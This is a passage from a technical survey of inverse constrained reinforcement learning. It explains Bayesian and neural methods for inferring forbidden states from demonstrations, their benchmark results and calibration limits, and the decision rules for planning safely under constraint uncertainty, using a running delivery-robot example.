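The probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the robot's building, V at the entrance is about 10.14 when every route is open and 8.13 when only the courtyard is closed. The corridor's Q is 8 in both cases, which gives exp(8 − 10.14) = 0.117 and exp(8 − 8.13) = 0.88, as in the table above. Forbidding a single cell can change V in every state from which the demonstrator might have reached that cell, so the learner has to repeat the calculation for each new proposal, and a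 chain of ten thousand proposals requires solving about ten thousand planning problems.

The likelihood is a product with one factor per step, so a learner can use trajectory fragments or isolated state-action pairs by leaving out the factors for steps it did not see. Papadimitriou and colleagues count this among the method's main advantages over earlier constraint inference, along with its ability to learn from suboptimal demonstrations and in environments where actions have random outcomes. The Boltzmann model accounts for the suboptimality, and the expectation inside Q accounts for the randomness.

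A proposed hierarchical variant infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them into an overall estimate. Splitting 100 cells into four blocks of 25 would replace a search over about 10³⁰ combinations with four searches over about 33.5 million each, and planning within a block would also take less computation. But a demonstrator's choice in one block can depend on which routes are open in another, which is a problem for any such division.

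Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which return a single estimate, and that the resulting policies are safer. They also report that the hierarchical variant is accurate and computationally efficient. Accuracy is different from calibration. A learner is calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the cells it gives a 0.9 probability of being forbidden are in fact forbidden. A method can locate an obstacle better than earlier methods and still be overconfident about it, which matters for a planner that accepts a stated level of risk because it relies on the probabilities themselves.

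### Boiling a posterior down to one answer

Liu and colleagues describe two ways to get a single constraint from BICRL's posterior: the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable hypothesis, and the expected a posteriori estimate, which averages over all the hypotheses.

Both lose information in the delivery example. After three trips, three hypotheses tie for most probable, at about 0.20 each: that a1 and c are forbidden, that a2 and c are forbidden, and that a1, a2 and c are all forbidden. A MAP estimate picks one arbitrarily. Because all three hypotheses forbid c, the estimate treats c as certainly forbidden, although the probability of that is only 0.59.

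The average keeps a probability for each cell, 0.67 for a1, 0.67 for a2 and 0.59 for c, but loses the connection between cells. A planner that treated a1 and a2 as independent would multiply 0.33 by 0.33 and get a probability of about 0.11 that the courtyard is open. Under the full posterior, the probability is 0.0007, because the demonstrations are strong evidence that at least one of the two cells is forbidden. Keeping the samples avoids both problems, since each sample is a complete hypothesis that a planner can check a whole route against.

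Researchers have mainly used BICRL in discrete state spaces, because sampling a forbidden set in a continuous space is intractable. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead approximates a posterior by variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and can use a neural network to do so.

### Constraints that apply only during part of a task

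A robot that slides a clamp along a pipe has to keep the clamp aligned with the pipe, but only while the two are together. A learner that fits a single constraint to the whole demonstration will either miss the alignment rule or enforce it everywhere. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) divide a single demonstration into subtasks, each with its own goal and constraints.

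The learner does not know the number of subtasks in advance, so the prior has to allow for any number. Park and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, under which each observed step joins an existing subtask with probability proportional to the number of steps already in it, or starts a new subtask with probability proportional to a constant η. Each constraint requires a measured feature, such as the angle between clamp and pipe, to stay within a fixed distance of its average value during that subtask. The likelihood is again Boltzmann, with a parameter α for confidence in the demonstrator.

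Their sampler alternates between reassigning steps to subtasks and choosing a goal and a set of constraints for each subtask. To avoid planning again at every proposal, the method divides each feature's range into a limited number of values and computes Q for the potential goals and constraints before sampling starts. During sampling, it looks up the nearest stored result. This is feasible partly because the method allows only two options for each subtask, either all the constraints whose features stayed consistent or none. It therefore cannot infer that one consistent feature reflects a constraint while another is a coincidence.

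Park and colleagues tested the model in simulated navigation and manipulation and on two tool-handling tasks with a real robot arm. They report that it reproduced locally constrained behaviour that the other methods could not, and that it also worked in new settings, such as a pipe with several bends. The planner receives only the most frequent combination of goals and constraints in the samples, with no measure of its uncertainty.

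### Rankings in place of planning

Papadimitriou and Brown's 2024 method, Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL), removes the planning step by using demonstrations that a person has sorted into groups from best to worst. The worse groups contain violations, so the learner can infer what is forbidden by comparing trajectories that broke a rule with trajectories that did not, rather than from safe behaviour alone.

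Each state has a list of features φ(s), such as the distance to the goal or whether the state lies in a certain region. The reward is

r(s) = (wₙ + c ∘ wₚ) · φ(s)

Here wₙ contains the known weights of the nominal reward, wₚ contains the unknown penalties, and c contains a zero or a one for each feature. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in c removes the corresponding penalty.

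To connect these weights to the rankings, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the average rewards per step of two demonstrations, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(β Rᵢ) / (exp(β Rᵢ) + exp(β Rⱼ))

This resembles the Boltzmann likelihood, but the denominator has only two terms, both from trajectories the learner already has. The learner can therefore test a new constraint by rescoring the recorded demonstrations, without working out what else the demonstrator might have done. Sorting demonstrations into groups also yields many comparisons for little effort, because every demonstration in a better group counts as preferred to every one in a worse group. The experiments with three groups of 60 have 10,800 such pairs.

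Averaging over steps keeps demonstrations from dominating merely because they are long, but it also makes a violation count for less in a longer trajectory. A single step with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 10 in a ten-step trajectory and by 1 in a hundred-step one.

### Margins for severity

A ranking shows which of two violations is worse but contains little information about how much worse. If the scaled difference in reward between two demonstrations is 5, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better one a 99.3 per cent chance of being ranked higher. A difference of 50 raises this to almost 100 per cent, which hardly improves the fit. The learned penalties for scraping a branch and injuring a pedestrian could therefore be similar.

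Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin m from the better demonstration's scaled reward before the comparison:

exp(β Rᵢ − m) / (exp(β Rᵢ − m) + exp(β Rⱼ))

With a margin of 5, a difference of 5 gives only an even chance, so to explain a confident preference the learner has to find penalties that push the two groups further apart. The person states roughly how the gaps between groups compare rather than setting m directly. For example, they might say that the step from bad to very bad is four times the step from good to bad. The method then runs the inference for several candidate sets of margins and keeps a set whose average rewards match that description. This tuning requires extra runs of the sampler, which use up part of the computation saved.

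The sampling loop resembles the one above. At each iteration, it picks a feature at random and either flips its binary value (zero or one) or adds Gaussian noise to its penalty. It accepts any change that does not lower the likelihood, and accepts a worse one with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. The rule has no prior term, which amounts to assuming a flat prior.

### What the preference method recovered

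The first two experiments used a point moving in a plane and a simulated robot arm (Fetch-Reach). Each had two forbidden regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100 for the point and 20 and 100 for the arm. The method received the regions as features, so it had to learn which of four features carried penalties and how large the penalties were, but not where the regions lay.

For the point, PBICRL correctly identified the two constraint features, while a comparison method without the binary variables penalised features that should have had no penalty. PBICRL's weights were close to the true ones even with all margins at zero, and tuning the margins improved its estimate of how severe the worse violation was. For the arm, Papadimitriou and Brown's project page shows safer behaviour under PBICRL's weights than under the comparison method's.

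In the other two experiments, the learner had to find where the constraint was. Two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, earned reward for running forwards and received a penalty for going beyond an unmarked line. The baseline was Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), which alternates between updating its constraint and training a new policy.

| Robot | True position of the line | Mean squared error, ICL | Mean squared error, PBICRL | Runtime, ICL | Runtime, PBICRL |
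|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 69.74 | 0.073 | 5.7 hours | 55 minutes |
| Ant | 10 | 103.37 | 0.20 | 6.3 hours | 53 minutes |

The square roots of ICL's errors are about 8.4 and 10.2, roughly the distance from the start to the line. Papadimitriou and Brown note that ICL tended to place the constraint near the starting states. PBICRL's typical error was less than half a unit. Papadimitriou and Brown describe PBICRL's runtime as an order of magnitude shorter, but the measured times differ by a factor of six to seven.

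The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence about the two algorithms than it appears in the table, because they learned from different data. PBICRL had 100 good demonstrations and 100 bad ones, labelled as such. ICL had 200 good demonstrations, some of which violated the constraint, and no labels to separate them. Trajectories labelled as bad make the problem much easier because they provide direct evidence about where the constraint lies. Outside simulation, however, somebody would have to violate the constraint to produce them. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the experiments did not test how consistently people would sort trajectories or judge the gaps between groups.

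PBICRL returns the most probable penalties and set of constraint features. Under a flat prior, these are the values that make the rankings most likely, which a maximum-likelihood search would also look for. The samples drawn during the run represent the uncertainty, but Papadimitriou and Brown evaluate only the final estimate in their experiments. They suggest using the posterior to choose informative questions and to design policies that meet safety criteria, but leave both to future work.

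## Uncertainty estimates for neural constraint models

The Bayesian samplers in the previous section work with a list of cells or a short list of features. Neither suits a simulated four-legged robot whose state is described by 113 numbers and whose actions are described by eight. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to represent the constraint in problems of this size. The method returns a single constraint, and three later methods add some form of uncertainty estimate.

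### A network that scores actions

The network takes a state and an action and returns a feasibility score ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. It replaces the yes-or-no permission in the Boltzmann likelihood:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z

To make the demonstrations more likely, the learner needs something to compare them with. It trains an imitator, a policy that pursues the nominal reward under the current constraint estimate. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then the difference between two averages:

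(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the imitator's trajectories)

Following this gradient raises the scores of what the expert does and lowers the scores of what the imitator does. The two averages cancel once the imitator behaves like the expert. The full method is a loop:

1. Train the imitator to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost, the average of 1 − ζ(τ), below a small limit.
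2. Sample trajectories from the imitator.
3. Update the network several times with the gradient above, plus a term that favours scores near 1 and so discourages unnecessary prohibitions.
4. Return to step 1.

Training the imitator takes most of the time, so the method uses each batch of the imitator's trajectories for several updates. It reweights every step by the ratio of the new score to the old one and stops early if the updated network would imply a very different policy.

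Anwar and colleagues tested the loop on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, which run more easily backwards but must not go too far in that direction. The imitators matched the expert's reward, as did a baseline that adds log ζ to the reward as a penalty. The researchers then transferred the constraint learned from Ant to a robot with a different body and reward, and to an Ant with two disabled legs. The new robots reached expert level only with the loop's constraint. The constraints from the penalty method and from a plain binary classifier prevented all violations, but robots using them earned less than robots that ignored the constraint, even though the latter's runs ended as soon as they broke it. The penalty method's excess restriction had not been apparent in the original task.

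A score of 0.9 doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, although it looks like a probability, because the network's weights encode only one constraint hypothesis. A state that neither the expert nor the imitator enters contributes nothing to either average, so its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Missing data and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as not knowing whether a cell is forbidden. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as a slippery floor that sometimes carries a robot into a cell it meant to avoid. More demonstrations can reduce epistemic uncertainty if they are informative, but they can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

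Suppose the delivery robot has a permitted path beside the basement cell c and slips into c on one trip in twenty. After three observed corridor trips, the probability that c is forbidden was 0.59, so the risk of a violation on one trip is 0.05 × 0.59, or about 3 per cent. Over 100 trips, the robot will almost certainly slip into c at least once, so its chance of breaking a rule at some point is about 59 per cent, the probability that c is forbidden. A planner that treated the 3 per cent risk as independent across trips would calculate 95 per cent, because it would ignore that c is either forbidden on every trip or on none.

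### A distribution over feasibility

Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), the method that *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces, addresses epistemic uncertainty. Its inputs are the same as before: demonstrations, a known reward and a simulator in which to train the imitator. For each state-action pair, the network now outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the feasibility score φ. (This β is unrelated to the demonstrator's rationality.)

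A Beta distribution has a mean of α / (α + β) and becomes narrower as α + β grows. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are about 0.09 and 0.03. The learner can therefore distinguish a rough estimate of 0.9 from a precise one.

VICRL fits its approximate posterior q by maximising

E_q[log P(D | φ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours constraints that make the demonstrations D likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for differing from the prior. Together they form a lower bound on the log-probability of D, and maximising this bound brings q as close to the posterior as the chosen family of distributions allows.

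To save computation, VICRL replaces the KL term with a sum over the state-action pairs in the data. If the data contain no evidence about a state, a true posterior equals the prior there. The VICRL objective has no term that pulls the estimate toward the prior at pairs outside the data, so the distribution there may be narrow or wide for reasons unrelated to the evidence. VICRL also gives each pair its own distribution, so it cannot represent that at least one of the courtyard cells a1 and a2 must be forbidden.

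The benchmark has five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with a forbidden region on one side, and two driving tasks built from traffic recorded on German motorways. The researchers chose the constraints themselves and trained expert agents to obey them, because nobody knows exactly which rules real drivers follow. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the policy breaks the true constraint, and the reward excludes anything earned after a violation. The single-score method in this table is the benchmark's version of the network above.

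| Task | Violations, single score | Violations, VICRL | Reward, single score | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,025 | 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,546 | 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 31% | 24% | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Driving, minimum distance | 41% | 31% | 2.15 | 4.60 |

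VICRL broke the constraint less often in six of the seven tasks, but still broke it in more than half of the Swimmer runs. The benchmark paper attributes the improvement to a cautious imitator that has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead describes VICRL as a method that returns the mean constraint. If the planner receives only the mean, it behaves the same under Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10), even though the second expresses more certainty.

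Good behaviour is also only weak evidence that the learner has found the right constraint. On four 7 × 7 grid maps, VICRL and most of the other methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered differed considerably from the true ones and usually forbade too much.

### Random outcomes and generated demonstrations

A distribution over constraints represents uncertainty about the constraints, but not about the effects of actions, such as moving across a slippery floor. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) therefore treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its method, UAICRL, takes demonstrations, a known reward and a simulator, and returns a cost function and a policy trained to limit the risk of high costs.

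For the aleatoric part, a second network predicts the whole distribution of the total cost that the agent will incur from a state onwards. If C is the cost of the current step, S′ the next state and γ the discount factor, the total cost Z follows the relation

Z(s) = C + γ Z(S′)

where the equality holds between distributions. The network represents Z by 64 quantiles and updates them as the agent gathers experience. The policy then has to keep a risk measure of Z below a tiny limit, rather than its average. The experiments use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. A path that always costs 0.05 and a path that costs 1 on one trip in twenty have the same average cost, but over the worst 5 per cent of trips they average 0.05 and 1.

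How cautious this makes the agent depends on the chosen fraction. Xu and Liu set it to 0.25 for Half-Cheetah and Pendulum and 0.95 for Ant, Walker and Swimmer. By their definition, a level of 0.95 means averaging over the worst 95 per cent of outcomes, which is close to the ordinary average.

For the epistemic part, UAICRL uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the constraint network's units to obtain several slightly different networks. It measures their disagreement about an unfamiliar trajectory by mutual information:

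entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If one network gives a trajectory a 0.95 chance of being permitted and another gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the mutual information is about 0.71 bits. If both give 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because the networks agree even though each is unsure.

UAICRL tries to lower this measure by adding artificial trajectories to the training data. It trains one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on the imitator's. Each starts from an initial state and picks actions in proportion to a learned flow, which is larger for actions that tend to lead to the end points of recorded trajectories. UAICRL labels all trajectories from the expert's generator "permitted" and all those from the imitator's "not permitted".

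These labels are assumptions about the constraint, since nobody checks whether the generated trajectories are safe. In the delivery example, a generator trained on corridor trips might produce a basement trip that ends at the same door, and the learner would then treat the basement as permitted. The training objective also rewards the individual networks for high entropy on unfamiliar trajectories. They can all satisfy this term by outputting 0.5, which reduces the mutual information to zero even though they have learned nothing about the constraint. Low mutual information after training is therefore poor evidence that the learner has identified the constraint.

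The method still improved behaviour in several tasks. Xu and Liu added random noise to the robots' movements, deliberately limited the number of demonstrations and trained each method with four random seeds. At the highest noise level, the averages were:

| Task | Violations, single score | Violations, VICRL | Violations, UAICRL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 67% | 57% | 7% | 615 | 1,714 |
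| Ant | 52% | 37% | 42% | 642 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92 | 400 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 88% | 86% | 106 | 177 |
| Pendulum | 93% | 91% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

UAICRL greatly reduced violations in Half-Cheetah and Pendulum but made little or no difference to them in the other tasks, although it earned the most reward in all five. VICRL's violation rate for Half-Cheetah was 0 per cent in the earlier benchmark and 57 per cent here, which shows how much these figures depend on the noise and the amount of data. On three grid maps where one action in a hundred was random, UAICRL broke the constraint in 13, 9 and 34 per cent of runs, compared with 35, 33 and 45 per cent for VICRL.

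Further experiments tested the two components separately. When the agents received the true constraint, training with CVaR usually led to fewer violations than training with the average cost, but it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward. On the grid maps, the constraint learned with generated trajectories had fewer unnecessary prohibitions than the one learned with the single-score method. This is evidence that the assumption behind the labels was useful on those maps.

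### Requesting a level of confidence

Neither method lets a user choose how confident to be that the learned constraint is strict enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces CA-ICRL, which takes a confidence level λ as input and is meant to guarantee that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one with probability at least λ.

The paper defines φ(τ) as the share of people who would judge a trajectory τ to be safe. The learner describes its epistemic uncertainty about this share with a Beta distribution, then uses a low quantile of that distribution in place of the mean. Formally, the score φ*(τ) is the 1 − λ quantile, so that

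P(φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ)) ≥ λ

Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.9. A user who asks for 70 per cent confidence gets a score of about 0.87, which falls to 0.77 at 90 per cent and 0.60 at 99 per cent. Lower scores mean a stricter constraint. The score falls less when the distribution is narrower. Beta(90, 10) has the same mean, but its score at 90 per cent confidence is 0.86.

The training loop is the same as for the single-score network, except that φ*(τ) replaces ζ(τ) in the likelihood. The network computes the two parameters of the Beta distribution by comparing τ with every demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction between 0 and 1 to a count of evidence that τ is permitted, and another fraction to a count of evidence that it is not. With more demonstrations, the counts can grow and the distribution can narrow.

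This also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the method learns a constraint and a policy. If the policy earns less than the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again, expecting the constraint to loosen. On the Walker task with 80 per cent confidence, raising the minimum reward from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed. Adding demonstrations eventually helps little, as 20,000 gave only slightly better results than 300.

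A low reward can have causes other than missing data. If a1 and c are both forbidden, the delivery robot has to wait and earns 0 no matter how many trips it observes. A policy can also earn little because its training went badly. The test also doesn't identify which demonstrations to collect. Qiu and colleagues address this problem by choosing the start and goal of each new demonstration.

The experiments used the driving tasks and the same five robots with more noise, and repeated each run 50 times. At 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30 per cent on every robot except Pendulum, where CA-ICRL still did better than the four baselines, including VICRL. It also earned more reward than the baselines. When the researchers raised the confidence on the Walker task from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 per cent, violations and rewards both fell. A user can therefore accept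 less reward in return for fewer violations by changing a single setting. The method is slow because it compares trajectories, and the robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

### What 70 per cent confidence refers to

The promised constraint is at least as strict as the true one, so it must be strict enough for every trajectory at once. The formula covers only one trajectory at a time. If a constraint were strict enough with probability 0.9 for each of ten independent trajectories, it would be strict enough for all ten with a probability of only about 0.35.

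The probability is also only as good as the fitted Beta distribution, and the likelihood does little to ensure that the distribution has the right width, because it depends on the distribution only through the quantile. For any score and any confidence level, some Beta distribution has that score as its quantile at that level. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore learn the same constraint at 30 per cent confidence as at 90 per cent, with a different spread around it.

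The counting in the network links the spread to the number of demonstrations. If the counts simply add up from a starting value of 1, the 90 per cent score can reach at most 0.977 with 100 demonstrations and 0.992 with 300. Part of the loosening with more data would then come from the design, whatever the demonstrations contain. In the delivery example, twenty corridor trips reveal no more about a1 than three do. Unless the network learned to give the extra comparisons no weight, it would become more certain without new evidence. The paper does not prove that the requested confidence holds.

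The paper's main evidence is that the violation rate stays below 1 − λ, but this rate is different from the probability that the learned constraint is too lax. A constraint can be too lax in a place where the policy never goes, and then it causes no violations. It can also be strict enough almost everywhere but too lax at one profitable spot, which a reward-maximising policy will tend to find on every run. In the robot tasks, the two quantities can coincide. If the true boundary is at −3, a robot that always runs up to the learned boundary breaks the rule every time when that boundary is at −3.1, and never when it is at −2.9. If 30 per cent of training runs put the boundary too far out, the average violation rate would be 30 per cent. This correspondence does not hold for constraints with more than one boundary. The paper lists as a limitation that its policies may still violate the true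 constraint.

Whether a learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one also depends on what counts as the true constraint. Qadri and colleagues found that these methods recover the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than only the failure states. The tube contains all the failure states, so it is strict enough for the demonstrator's robot, but it may not be for a robot that moves differently.

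### Calibration in undemonstrated states

No reported result establishes whether the uncertainty estimates are calibrated in undemonstrated states. The papers that introduced VICRL and UAICRL mainly measured violation rates and rewards. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (CA-ICRL) does measure calibration, using 500 simulated trajectories, half of them permitted. It computes expected calibration error by sorting the predictions into five bins and averaging the gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy. CA-ICRL had a smaller error than VICRL on four robots and a similar one on Pendulum.

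The overall error covers all 500 trajectories without separating those that resemble the demonstrations from those that don't. If 400 resembled them and had an error of 0.02, and the other 100 had an error of 0.4, the overall error would still be below 0.1. The measure also doesn't test whether the method achieves the requested confidence, because a score deliberately set below the best estimate should not match the observed frequency. To test this directly, one could train the method many times on fresh sets of demonstrations and count how often the learned constraint forbids everything the true one forbids.

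The benchmark tasks make this gap harder to notice. Their designers put each forbidden region where the reward attracts the robot, so that the constraint would affect its behavior. The imitator therefore keeps trying to enter the region during training, which gives the learner plenty of data about it even though the expert never goes there. The delivery robot's basement is different because neither the expert nor an imitator with the same reward has much reason to enter it. Anwar and colleagues came closer to testing such places in their transfer experiments, since a robot with a new reward may have reason to enter them, but they evaluated a single constraint without any estimate of uncertainty.

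*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses action values, which estimate how much future reward an action leads to, instead of estimating the constraint. It raises the values of demonstrated actions and keeps the values of actions in undemonstrated states lower on average, because those states may be unsafe. This makes the agent less likely to leave the demonstrated states, and the method aims to help it return to safety if it does. However, the method produces no explicit constraint that a user could inspect to see what the agent treats as forbidden, or transfer to another robot.

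## Planning against many possible constraints

A decision rule is a procedure that turns a set of constraint hypotheses into a plan. Two robots with the same beliefs about what is forbidden can behave differently if they use different decision rules. One may avoid every route that could violate a constraint, while the other accepts some risk in exchange for a better route.

In the closed-corridor example, the decision rule determines whether the delivery robot moves. If the people carrying parcels always took the best permitted route, six hypotheses remain. If the robot considers these six equally likely, the path through a1, worth 9, violates a constraint with probability 2/3, and the path through c, worth 7, with probability 1/2. Waiting is worth 0 and never violates a constraint.

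### Five decision rules

Let R(τ) be the nominal reward of a plan τ, and let v(τ, h) be 1 if hypothesis h forbids any step of the plan and 0 otherwise. The probability of a violation is then p(τ) = Σ P(h) v(τ, h), summed over the version space V. Some rules also need a penalty L for a violation, in the same units as the reward.

- Obey every surviving hypothesis: maximise R(τ) among the plans with v(τ, h) = 0 for every h in V.
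- Chance constraint: maximise R(τ) among the plans with p(τ) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerated risk.
- Expected penalty: maximise R(τ) − L p(τ).
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): maximise the average of R(τ) − L v(τ, h) over the worst fraction α of cases.
- Minimax regret: minimise the largest value, over all h in V, of B(h) − (R(τ) − L v(τ, h)), where B(h) is the reward of the best plan that h permits.

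The robot's choice depends on the rule and on the value of δ or L:

| Rule | Takes the path through a1 | Takes the path through c | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every surviving hypothesis | never | never | always |
| Chance constraint | δ at least 2/3 | δ from 1/2 to just under 2/3 | δ below 1/2 |
| Expected penalty | L below 12 | L between 12 and 14 | L above 14 |
| CVaR over the worst half | L below 9 | never | L above 9 |
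| Minimax regret | L below 11 | never | L above 11 |

Obeying every surviving hypothesis protects the robot whichever one is true, and it requires no probabilities. But a single far-fetched hypothesis can block a route, and if the guaranteed-safe set contains no route to the goal, there is no feasible plan. The delivery robot has a fallback only because it is always allowed to wait, whereas an aeroplane that cannot stop in mid-air might have no fallback.

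A chance constraint lets the planner ignore some hypotheses as long as their total probability is at most δ. No plan is feasible if even the safest option has a risk above δ. Engineers usually allow a risk of a few per cent, and at that level the delivery robot waits, just as it does when it obeys every hypothesis. It would use the basement only if the limit allowed a one-in-two chance of breaking a rule. A chance constraint also doesn't penalise differences in risk below the limit. With δ = 0.1, a planner will accept a 9 per cent risk instead of a 1 per cent risk for a tiny gain in reward.

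With an expected penalty, every plan has a score, so the planner can always choose one. The path through a1 scores 9 − 2L/3 and the basement path scores 7 − L/2. Both scores are 1 at L = 12, and the basement path's score reaches zero at L = 14. Someone has to choose L, and here a small change can switch the robot from one path to the other or stop it altogether. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. If the path through a1 were worth 90, a robot with L = 100 would take it, despite a two-in-three chance that it is forbidden. This fits poorly with the idea that a constraint holds however large the reward for breaking it.

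CVaR protects against bad outcomes that an average would hide. In the previous section, Xu and Liu applied it to chance in the environment. Here the outcome varies because the robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true. With L = 10, the path through a1 scores 2.33 on average but −1 over its worst half of cases. The basement path scores −3 over its worst half, so the robot waits. The robot never takes the basement path when it considers only the worst half of cases, because both paths always break a rule in those cases and the path through a1 has the higher reward. If it considers the worst 80 per cent instead, the basement path is best when L is between 9.6 and 11.2.

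Minimax regret guards against missed opportunities as well as violations. If the robot waits, its largest regret is 9, which occurs when the path through a1 was permitted. If it takes the path through a1, its largest regret is L − 2, which occurs when a1 is forbidden and the basement is open. If it takes the basement path, its largest regret is L + 2, which occurs when c is forbidden and a1 is not. The robot therefore never takes the basement path, although that path is less likely to violate a constraint. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely hypothesis can determine which plan is chosen. When L is finite, it always gives a plan. When L is infinite, only guaranteed-safe plans have finite regret, and if there are none, minimax regret can't distinguish between the plans.

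### A chance constraint over infinitely many hypotheses

The delivery robot only has to add up six probabilities, but a robot in continuous space has infinitely many hypotheses, since the edge of an obstacle could be anywhere within some range. Chou and colleagues developed a planner for this case in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. Their earlier planner stayed within the guaranteed-safe set, which is often too small or too fragmented to contain a route.

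The method represents each hypothesis as a point whose coordinates are the unknown parameters. Suppose a forbidden rectangle's left and bottom edges are known, but its right edge could be anywhere from 3 to 4 and its top edge anywhere from 5 to 9. The consistent hypotheses then fill a 1-by-4 rectangle in this parameter space. The method searches for the largest box of parameter values in which every point satisfies the KKT conditions from the section on version spaces. It removes that box from the search and repeats until no consistent hypotheses remain. Chou and colleagues prove that, for constraints made of boxes, this process ends after finitely many rounds and covers every consistent hypothesis.

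To turn this set into a belief, they assume that the demonstration was equally likely under every hypothesis for which it is locally optimal. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of any group of consistent hypotheses is then the group's share of the set's volume. The delivery robot's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2 come from the same kind of reasoning. Under this model, unlike the Boltzmann model, watching more corridor trips does not raise the robot's probability that the basement is forbidden.

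A uniform prior over the edges is still an assumption that affects the plan. When Chou and colleagues instead made each obstacle's probability proportional to its size, the planned routes became more cautious.

The chance constraint requires the probability that a route is safe, which is the total probability of all the hypotheses that permit it. These can form a complicated shape in many dimensions, and computing its volume exactly is usually intractable. The planner avoids this by choosing the route together with some boxes of hypotheses that the route must obey. It minimises the cost of the route subject to three conditions:

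- the route is safe under every hypothesis in the chosen boxes;
- the boxes lie inside the consistent set and do not overlap;
- their total volume is at least 1 − ε times the volume of the consistent set, where ε is the tolerated risk.

In the rectangle example, a route that passes over the obstacle at a height of 8 is safe if the top edge is anywhere from 5 to 8. That covers three quarters of the hypotheses, which is enough if ε is 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the route has to climb to 8.6. Any route the planner finds meets the chance constraint, because the boxes can leave out hypotheses under which the route is safe but cannot include ones under which it is unsafe. The planner may miss a better route if a limited number of boxes can't cover enough of the hypotheses under which that route is safe.

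Chou and colleagues also use two versions without a fixed ε. The first aims to break as few rules as possible by finding the route with the smallest achievable ε. It always gives an answer if the robot can physically reach the goal while satisfying the known constraints. The second also accounts for cost, by minimising the cost divided by the probability of safety. A route that costs 10 and is safe with probability 0.5 has a ratio of 20, so the planner chooses one that costs 15 and is safe with probability 0.9, which has a ratio of 16.7.

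For robots with complicated dynamics or constraints, even the box version can be too hard to solve. The planner then draws a finite sample of hypotheses. It can look for a path that violates as few of them as possible (Minimum Constraint Removal), or search a network of possible movements, penalizing each movement that might be blocked (the Blindfolded Traveler's Problem). Both methods are more flexible, but a path that is safe under the sampled hypotheses may not meet the chance constraint under the full belief.

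### Changing the plan on the way

A robot often learns about the constraint as it moves. After each sensor reading, the method by Chou and colleagues removes the hypotheses that the reading contradicts. It then plans again and switches to the new plan if the old one has become unsafe or the new one is better.

A bump sensor shows that one state is forbidden, while a laser scanner can classify thousands of points at once. A robot arm may detect resistance without identifying which part of it has touched something, so the contact shows only that at least one of many points is forbidden. Similarly, a route the demonstrator declined shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden.

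Replanning can take too long for a moving robot, so the method can prepare contingency plans in advance. It needs them only at places on the route that might be forbidden, because the robot will not learn anything surprising elsewhere. This assumes no obstacles exist outside the model. The planner also has to limit how many possible sensor readings it considers and how far ahead it branches.

A contingency plan can make a risky destination much more attractive if the robot can check whether it is forbidden before entering. Suppose the delivery robot could see from the doorway whether a1 is forbidden, could do the same at c, and lost no reward by walking between them. It would go to a1 first and use that path if permitted, then try c, and wait if both were forbidden. Its average reward would be 9/3 + (2/3)(1/2)(7), or about 5.3, without any violations. A robot that learns only by bumping into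 things can't follow this plan without risking a violation.

### What the adaptive planner achieved

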